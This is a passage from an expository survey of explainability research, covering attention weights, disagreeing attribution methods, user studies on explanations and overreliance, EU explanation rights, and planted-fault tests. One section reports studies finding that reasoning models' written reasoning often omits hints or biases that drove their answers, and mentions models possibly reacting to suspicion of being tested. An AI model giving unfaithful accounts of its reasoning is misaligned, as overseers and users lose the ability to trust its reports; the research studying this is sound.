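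The researchers then looked for different weights that would give the same prediction. One model gave a scathing review a score of 0.01, close to the negative end, and attended to "waste" in "what a waste of time". When they moved the weight to other words, mainly "was", the score was still 0.01. The recurrent network has already mixed information from the whole text into every list, so the list for "was" may carry information about "waste". In simpler models without this mixing, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on the same reviews was about 0.65.

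Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each review. The average review had 179 weights, and the model used them to compute a single number, so many different sets of weights can be expected to give the same output. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights.

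Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. They succeeded, but the new weights usually differed less from the originals than those in the earlier experiment. They also used each set of weights to guide a simple classifier that processed every word without its context. On IMDb, its F1 score was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights did contain information about which words mattered. In their view, attention provides one possible explanation among others.

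Both sides of the dispute over attention as explanation had a point. Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention is a noisy, unreliable guide to importance. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either position, and Naim and Asher (2024) argued in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that the formal arguments against attention were incorrect. The dispute is now mostly of historical interest because it concerned classifiers with a single attention mechanism, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) pointed out in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, and transformers have attention in every layer.

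### Methods that disagree with one another

Jain and Wallace used gradients and leave-one-out as reference measures in their comparison, though they said neither was the ground truth. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether such measures agree with each other. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the average rank correlation between LIME and integrated gradients ranged from 0.11 to 0.29 across five datasets. Correlations were much higher only for closely related methods. They ranged from 0.39 to 0.55 between integrated gradients and a method derived from it.

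Neely and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop validating one method by its agreement with another. They suggest trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this would select explanations for their plausibility.

Disagreement between explanation methods causes problems in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had encountered such disagreement. One described a refused loan for which one method showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting against refusal. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

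The researchers also compared six methods on a classifier of news stories. For each pair of methods, they compared the eleven words each method ranked as most important and measured the share that both placed at the same rank. This share was below 0.1 for most pairs. The measure is very strict, since two identical lists would score zero if the first word of one were moved to the end. A more lenient measure, the share of words in both lists regardless of rank, reached 0.61 for one pair of gradient methods.

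Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong. In the "not good" example, leave-one-out and integrated gradients gave different scores because they measured different things. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) attributes most disagreement to such differences in measurement rather than in quality. Sarpong and Commey add that some disagreement is unavoidable because no method can satisfy a short list of intuitive requirements together. They recommend checking that two methods explain the same output, with the same baseline, before interpreting a difference between them.

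Newer tools have a similar problem. Sparse autoencoders have so many features that researchers use language models to describe them, and often to score the descriptions too. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *DECODE* that different models often write contradictory descriptions of the same feature, and that different scoring methods can disagree about the same description. Their software treats agreement among several models as a sign of reliability, but a person still checks selected cases because models that agree may share a bias.

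### Reasons that models write themselves

A chatbot can also explain an answer in words, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. That reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it.

Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is accurate by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and asking the question with and without it. If the model's answer changes to B only when the hint is present, the hint influenced the answer, and an accurate explanation should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) concludes that reasoning models' explanations do not always report what influenced their answers.

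*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied the test to 12 reasoning models with published weights and collected 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer. It checked both the reasoning and the final answer for any acknowledgement:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | about 32% |
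| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A developer who can read the reasoning would find the hint acknowledged in almost 88% of cases, but a user who sees only the answer would find it acknowledged in about a third. The results varied widely, and for some models and hints, more than 90% of cases acknowledged the hint only in the reasoning. The 88% figure is a generous measure of faithfulness, since a model can mention a hint without saying that the hint decided its answer.

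Planted hints are artificial, and a more natural cause of a model's answer may be harder to spot. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and also when asked whether Y is greater than X, giving an argument each time. At least one argument must be bad, and neither is likely to reveal why the model favours "yes".

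They also found plainly illogical steps in some of the models' solutions to problems, and asked the models to assess those solutions in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an illogical step in each of its 13 solutions with a confirmed error. The researchers take this to suggest that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also reported illogical steps in 40 of its other 56 solutions, so its verdicts are weak evidence of what it could recognise while writing.

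In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of 14 television shows and asked it to choose two for a short story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 attempts, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 attempts. The stated reason is plausible, but the show's position in the list mattered far more.

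A model's reasoning can also leave out a decision. In another request, the user described Woodrow Wilson as a fascist dictator in an alternate history. Qwen3-8B wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts, and in 27 its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the model wrote about the peace-seeking leader only 3 times.

### Predicting what the model will do

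Both of these cases come from an August 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, who test whether an explanation helps somebody predict what a model will do when the input changes. Earlier researchers called this property counterfactual simulatability.

They built an automated pipeline to find suitable cases. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies, flags unexpected behaviour and then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause.

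In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, about a script with this function:

`randomNum(max, min)` returns `floor(random × max) + min`

With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies (87%), evidently because it gave more weight to the parameter names "max" and "min" than to the arithmetic. When the pipeline renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake occurred in 1 of 30 replies. With "upper" and "lower", it occurred in about 57%. With the original names, adding a code comment that explained what the parameters did lowered the rate only from 87% to 73%.

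The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. A second model, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five requests to one of three tools that read the target model's activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations.

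The table gives the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the chance that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
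| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. More requests per claim made no difference, nor did an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to improve the instructions. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without reasoning, and for Gemma when the researchers removed all their quality filters, which raised the number of claims to 4,433.

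The predictors did use the tools' output. Natural language autoencoders, which can also invent details, changed Opus's verdict on about one claim in eight. Most of these changes were towards "this edit will have no effect", so Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

In one such case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's sentences were about famous streamers, and xQc is one. Opus first put the chance that changing the default would affect this behaviour at 56%, then lowered it to 32% after reading the sentences. Changing the default stopped the behaviour, so the sentences had suggested the wrong cause, though they were relevant to the topic.

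The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second, which seems to be the general problem. The natural language autoencoder's outputs stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims.

Supporters of these tools may reply that their purpose is to suggest causes for researchers to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested a cause, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. In every case, the autoencoder's suggestion was among the model's first three guesses in at least six attempts out of ten.

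### What models can report about themselves

The target models' own explanations did no better than the tools. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B why they behaved as they did, then showed the replies to five predictors of varying ability. No predictor was better at predicting the effects of edits with the replies than with the conversation alone. After the researchers trained the models on the pipeline's explanations, the models' replies helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the models gave specific reasons with great confidence and were often wrong.

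Mayne and colleagues (2026), however, found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that models' explanations of their own behaviour help people or other models to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues note that this study used decisions about structured tables of data, whereas their own used odd behaviour on open-ended requests. Self-explanations may be more useful when a decision depends on a few named factors.

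Training worked better when the models only had to answer yes or no to whether an edit would change their behaviour. They improved a lot and roughly matched Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation. To test whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. Without such an advantage, a model's account of itself deserves no more trust than an outsider's. The question is still open, because another team did find an advantage with the same two models in a narrower test with planted hints.

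### Why prediction is a harder test

An explanation can be convincing and still fail this test. A reader who believed that Qwen chose *Phineas and Ferb* for its fame would expect the same choice wherever the show appeared on the list, and would be wrong. The imaginary maps of random words and punctuation would also fail, because readers couldn't use them to predict what happens when a word changes. But a faithful account of an odd model can pass, however strange it looks. Someone who learns that "Broncos" makes no difference can correctly predict the answer to a question about the Panthers.

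An explanation could pass this test without describing the model's internal steps, because two different mechanisms can respond to the same edits in the same way. But both kinds of user in the 2019 argument mostly need to know how the model behaves. A developer wants to know which other inputs the model will fail on, and an end user wants to know whether an irrelevant detail produced the answer.

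The null result doesn't cover tools that change the prompt or the activations. The researchers excluded these because the right answers came from changing the prompt. Leave-one-out and LIME, which closely resemble the experiments that supplied the answers, were therefore not tested. Tools that trace a computation through the weights might also find the causal links that these three missed. Anyone who can run a model can try an edit instead of predicting its effect, so the tools matter most where no such check exists, for example when researchers want to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model. Failure on easier questions suggests that the tools would fail in those cases too, but it isn't direct evidence that they would.

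The evidence for a tool would be convincing if a predictor did clearly better with the conversation and the tool's explanation than with the conversation alone, on faults from ordinary use and with edits that were not used to produce the explanation. The gain should also disappear when the predictor receives an explanation of a different conversation, because otherwise the extra text might be helping for unrelated reasons.

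Convincing evidence against the tools would require knowing how much better a predictor could have done, which Karvonen and colleagues say is unknown. One test would be to show the predictor the outcomes of a few related edits, such as renaming only "max" in Gemma's function, and have it predict the rest. A score well above 0.81 would show that better predictions were possible and that the tools had failed to supply the information. Otherwise, the remaining effects might be unpredictable without running the edits.

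## Whether explanations help end users

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations on language models that had to predict another model. An end user is a person, often in a hurry, and may want something other than a prediction. Suppose a chatbot rejects the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A puzzled user might want any of four things:

- to predict the model, for instance to know whether it would give the same verdict on a claim about solar panels
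- to tell whether this verdict is right
- to contest a decision that somebody based on the verdict, such as the removal of a post
- to feel less confused

A fluent explanation may end the user's confusion whether or not the model's verdict is right, so success at one goal is weak evidence of success at another. Researchers have nevertheless often measured one and reported success at another. For example, they have treated high ratings as a sign of usefulness, or people's willingness to follow a model as a sign of better judgement.

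### Predicting the model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. Their 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new ones. They then studied the same 16 examples again, with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the other test, students saw a text, the model's prediction and an edited version of the text, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The model was wrong on half the items, so students could not succeed by always giving the correct label.

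In Hase and Bansal's study, students without explanations correctly predicted 62.7% of a model's outputs on film reviews and 70.7% on a table of personal data, where the model guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000. LIME, one of five explanation methods tested, raised the score by 11.3 points on the table but by only 1.0 on the reviews, where none of the methods clearly helped. The only other clear gain, 9.5 points on edited inputs, came from showing students a similar known case. Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one apparent effect in that many. The error margins were around nine points either way, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

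In one case where explanations failed, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method's explanation was only the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary" and changed two other words. Students could learn from the explanation that "bittersweet" was enough to keep the prediction positive, but not what would happen without it. After seeing explanations from the various methods, they got 7 of 13 answers right.

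### Following right and wrong advice

Most users want to know whether to follow the model when they make a decision. By 2020 several experiments had reported that explanations improve such decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at eight of these experiments and found that in all of them the model alone was more accurate than the people it advised. In one, people who had to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87% of the time. When the model is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them defer to it raises their accuracy, even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad advice.

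Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, and tested 1,626 participants. In judging whether beer reviews were positive, people working alone scored 82% and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's advice and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw LIME highlight the words behind the advice scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on book reviews or law-school admission questions either.

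The averages hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most of the model's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, and participants learned the right answer after every review, so they may have stopped relying on the model.

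A November 2026 experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern with a much newer model. The researchers asked 240 people with experience of used cars whether the prices in German listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose listings so that this advice matched the correct answers, set by three car experts, 75% of the time.

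| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

The second difference could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the two figures give the effect of explanations on accuracy when a share p of the advice is right:

change in accuracy = 4.7 × p − 2.3 × (1 − p)

For p = 0.75, this is a gain of about 3 points, which Mishra and colleagues report as a significant improvement. For p = 0.5, the gain is about 1 point, and it would become a loss if the model were right less than a third of the time. The same explanations, with the same effect on people, can therefore look helpful or harmful depending on how often the model is right. Even the most accurate group of participants scored only 66.9%, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every piece of advice.

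The researchers also showed some participants separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications. People followed the advice more when the two verdicts agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that the model was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts matched. Disagreement, which was meant to make people more cautious, didn't change their decisions. Overall, showing the separate verdicts reduced the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%.

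### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, explain results like these by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. Their best example is a maze. If a model's answer is only that a path exists, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the model also draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. In many computer science problems, as in the maze, finding a solution takes far longer than checking one. Checking can still leave the answer unsettled, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path works.

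When a model answers a factual question, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that contains the answer lets the reader check it. Highlighted words in a beer review may show what influenced the model's prediction, but to check that prediction, the reader still has to decide whether the review is positive.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In all five where the explanations let people verify the answer, the person and the model together did better than either alone. Fok and Weld could not credit explanations with such a gain in any of the other 24. The split is striking, but they already knew the results when they decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and five is a small number.

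If Fok and Weld are right, faithfulness hardly matters to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. A path through a maze is just as easy to check however the model found it. The 2019 argument was that explaining the *model* would help end users, but on this view reasons for the *answer* would often help them more. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may still help developers find faults.

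Chatbots already give reasons for their answers, so the practical question is whether people can use those reasons to catch errors. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability and propose a way to measure it. They sort a model's answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judges it correctly without seeing the justification. They then show the justification and take

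v = ¼ × (sum of the shares of correct judgements in the four groups)

Because v weights the four groups equally, a reader who accepts every answer does no better than one who guesses. That reader scores 1 on the two groups of right answers and 0 on the two groups of wrong ones, so v = 0.5. If the model is right 90% of the time, raw accuracy would give the same reader 90%, despite their catching no errors.

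In one test, 19 undergraduates judged whether answers to competition mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that justifications do harm, but there is no sign of a benefit. These students could work out the problems for themselves. When language models acted as readers and responded without reasoning first, justifications raised their accuracy from 55% to 85%, so a justification may help readers who would otherwise be guessing.

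The rest of the study used language models as readers. They agreed only moderately with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between the raw and released versions of one open model, Tulu 3.1, accuracy on school mathematics rose by 56 points while v barely changed. After one stage, which trains a model towards the answers that people prefer, readers were worse at catching mistakes. Among wrong answers that had fooled them at first, the share they caught after seeing the justification fell from 72% to 60%. The researchers suspect that more fluent writing makes mistakes more convincing.

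More accurate models also tended to have lower verifiability, though the few mistakes a strong model still makes are probably harder to catch anyway. Rewording the justifications or adding expressions of doubt didn't help. Verifiability improved only with new information, either from comparing an answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem or from a fact-check.

### Sources and evidence

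A link to a source is an obvious way to supply such information. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, with replies from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. ChatGPT wrote the replies, which came with or without supporting details and with or without three links. Kim and colleagues call the supporting details explanations, but don't claim the details describe how the model reached its answer.

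The first two columns of figures come from the experiment. The last two are calculated from the first two, on the assumption that people would behave the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy.

| Reply contains | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | People's accuracy if chatbot is right 50% of the time | If right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
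| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without explanations or sources, people followed wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people follow both right and wrong answers more often, while sources made them follow right answers more often and wrong answers less often. Sources alone give the best result for a chatbot that is right half the time, but adding an explanation is better for one that is right 90% of the time, because the user gains more by accepting right answers than by catching the occasional error.

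Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and overall, participants clicked on a link in about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the chatbot was wrong, those who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so part of that difference may be because those who clicked were more careful.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach in *Show me the evidence*. Their 208 participants saw claims that a language model had judged true or false, including the one about windmills, and could open two documents on the same screen with a click. They could use the model's verdict or choose to "do more research". One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. A second group also saw reasons for the verdict, with quotations from the documents, and a third saw reasons for the model's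 uncertainty. The second group's explanation of the windmill verdict, for instance, quoted a passage saying that within three years, a turbine on a good site could generate as much energy as went into building it. Participants could open the document and look for that passage.

This time 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants accepted 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups. Some checked the evidence and the explanation against each other. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic". Comments like this show that explanations can help people catch mistakes, but they don't measure how often this happens.

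Explanations also discouraged reading. In the group without them, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with them. Reading less saves time when the explanation represents the documents fairly. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation could also contain selective quotes, which people would find harder to notice in longer documents.

### Errors that readers notice

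Whether people notice an error in a model's reasoning also depends on the kind of error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture, a short scenario and a model's moral judgement with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had planted errors in most of the examples. Participants reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a necessary step removed. They also reported one in 16% of the cases with no error, so some of the reported errors were false alarms. Missing steps were also the most common fault in the reasoning that six models produced on their own.

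Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", made participants less likely to report an error, but it didn't change how much they said they trusted the model. Ordinary users probably catch fewer errors than the participants did, because nobody asks them to look for errors.

Contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. One reply said that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. If developers train models to contradict themselves less without making them more accurate, users may lose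 one of the few clues they notice.

### Feeling less puzzled

Explanations most reliably make people feel that they understand. In the same experiment, when a wrong answer came with an explanation but no sources, people's confidence in their own answer rose from 4.9 to 5.5 out of 7. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%, even though they should have stayed curious. The changes were almost the same when the answer was right.

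People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. In Bansal and colleagues' study, 70% of people who saw a human expert's highlights on beer reviews found the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence. The group that saw highlights was not significantly more accurate, however. Hase and Bansal found no sign that students predicted the model's behavior better after seeing explanations they had rated highly.

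Some people also mistake a model's stated reasons for an account of how it works. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine interpreted its replies as somewhat faithful descriptions of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this idea.

Asking a chatbot for more explanation does not reliably protect users from false information. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people working with a chatbot whose replies contained deliberately inserted false information. Some of those who accepted most of it did so after hesitating and asking follow-up questions. Those who accepted little tended to read the task carefully before starting and to edit what they pasted. These are correlations, so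 making people edit more might not make them more careful.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations increase overreliance, and Warren and colleagues that they need not. The figures are closer together than the conclusions:

| Study | Explanation | Followed wrong advice without it | Followed wrong advice with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no sources | Supporting details | 78.2% | 82.8% |
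| Kim and colleagues, with sources | Supporting details | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for the verdict | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Warren and colleagues | Reasons for the uncertainty | 35.5% | 32.1% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Reasons for the price verdict | 60.0% | 62.3% |

In four of the five comparisons, people followed wrong advice slightly more often when they had an explanation. Warren and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a rise of four points. Their result suggests only that there was no large increase.

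The studies differ much more in how often people followed wrong advice at all, probably largely because the tasks differed. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, anyone who rejected the chatbot's answer had to commit to the opposite answer, on a question chosen because most people get it wrong. Warren and colleagues' participants could reject a verdict without knowing the truth, by asking for more research, and they had the evidence in front of them. People judging a used car had photographs and specifications, but no document that settled what it was worth.

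The form of the explanation may also matter. Only explanations that gave reasons for uncertainty were associated with less acceptance of wrong advice. People who saw these explanations also accepted slightly fewer correct verdicts, and some found the explanations confusing, so they may have become slightly more cautious overall.

### Contesting a decision

Participants in these experiments never had to contest a decision, although this is the purpose for which European law most clearly requires explanations. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of credit. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of their own case.

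In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had given a poor result (C-203/22). The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

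An explanation of this kind resembles a perturbation test on one applicant's data. It gives the applicant something to check, such as a wrong address or a debt already repaid. It also has to be faithful, because an applicant who corrects an error that did not affect the refusal wastes an appeal.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. People seriously affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit, can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither right covers an ordinary chatbot answer unless somebody uses it to make such a decision.

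Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system still took effect on August 2, 2026. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only to systems classed as high-risk, so its practical starting date is less clear. The whole Act will be in effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

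### A study that could settle the question

A convincing experiment would give people a current model, in the form they normally use it, and questions whose answers matter to them. It would compare showing the answer alone with adding an explanation, the evidence, both, or a paragraph of equal length that gives no reasons. The paragraph without reasons would serve as a placebo, because any extra text may make an answer more persuasive. The main results would be how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones, reported separately. Explanations would count as helpful if people who saw them followed fewer wrong answers without following fewer right ones, and if this improvement was larger than with the evidence alone.

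The experiment would have to be large. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% in the share of wrong answers that people follow takes about 1,500 wrong answers in each group, even if every judgement is independent. Mishra and colleagues had 480 with explanations and 480 without. If the model is wrong only 5% of the time, each group needs 30,000 answers to include 1,500 wrong ones. Researchers avoid this by including far more errors than users normally meet, but people who see an error every second question are probably more watchful than those who see one a week. A company that runs a popular chatbot could do the experiment at a realistic error rate by varying what its users see and having experts check a sample of the answers.

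The other benefits need their own tests. To test whether explanations help users predict a model's answers, researchers could ask users to guess how it will answer an edited question. To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, a lender could randomly vary the explanations it gives to refused applicants, all of them meeting the legal minimum, while independent reviewers decide which refusals were mistaken. A useful explanation would lead more wrongly refused applicants to appeal and win, without encouraging the others to file appeals they are bound to lose.

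## Whether explanations reveal planted faults

Researchers have no list of an ordinary model's faults to check an explanation against, so they plant a fault themselves. They train a model to depend on something irrelevant, confirm that it does, and test whether people or software can find the problem when given an explanation of the model. They also need a model without the planted fault for comparison, because someone who calls every model faulty will catch all the planted faults.

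### Snow and message headers

Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with LIME. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky on snow and the other for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same photographs with LIME's highlights and answered again.

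The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25. But this fault was easy to spot, since nearly half the students had thought of snow without explanations. No group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some of the other 13 might have thought of snow on a second look.

Two further studies used the classifier that sorted messages about atheism and Christianity by header words such as "Posting". That fault came with the data, but the researchers knew about it and could measure the damage on 1,638 web pages about the same two subjects. They compared the classifier with a version trained on messages from which they had removed many of the misleading words:

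| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who compared the two classifiers by their performance on held-out messages would pick the worse one. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning saw explanations of how each classifier labeled a few messages, and most picked the better one. They did well even when the explanations came from a cruder method than LIME.

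Other workers repaired the original classifier. Each saw ten messages with ten highlighted words apiece and marked the words the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it without those words and passed the result to new workers, for three rounds in all. Each finished classifier took less than 11 minutes of work, and accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the web pages existed. The gain was larger when the software chose messages whose explanations together covered many of the important words than when it chose messages at random.

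### When nobody mentions the fault

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted less obvious faults in image models. One model estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers put a hospital's tag on every pre-puberty training image, so the model could identify that stage from the tag alone. Other models learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

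To confirm that a model had learned a fault, they added the signal to images that the model had placed in other classes and measured how often its answer changed to the class paired with the signal. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time, and clean if it happened less than 10% for every signal.

They tested saliency maps, concept scores and rankings of training images. A concept score measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. A ranking lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For the maps, the researchers used a similarity score on which they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hospital tag:

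| Maps compared | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation, another gradient method |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and clean models, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but highlighted it only somewhat less when the model ignored it. A developer could therefore wrongly conclude that a model relied on the tag. For the blurred background, the maps were unreliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

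Adebayo and colleagues read the last row as evidence that maps of ordinary images do not reveal the fault. By their own scale, that holds only for guided backpropagation, since the other methods produced quite different maps for faulty and clean models. But a developer with only one model cannot make that comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible irrelevant signals and told the others nothing. The table gives the median ratings:

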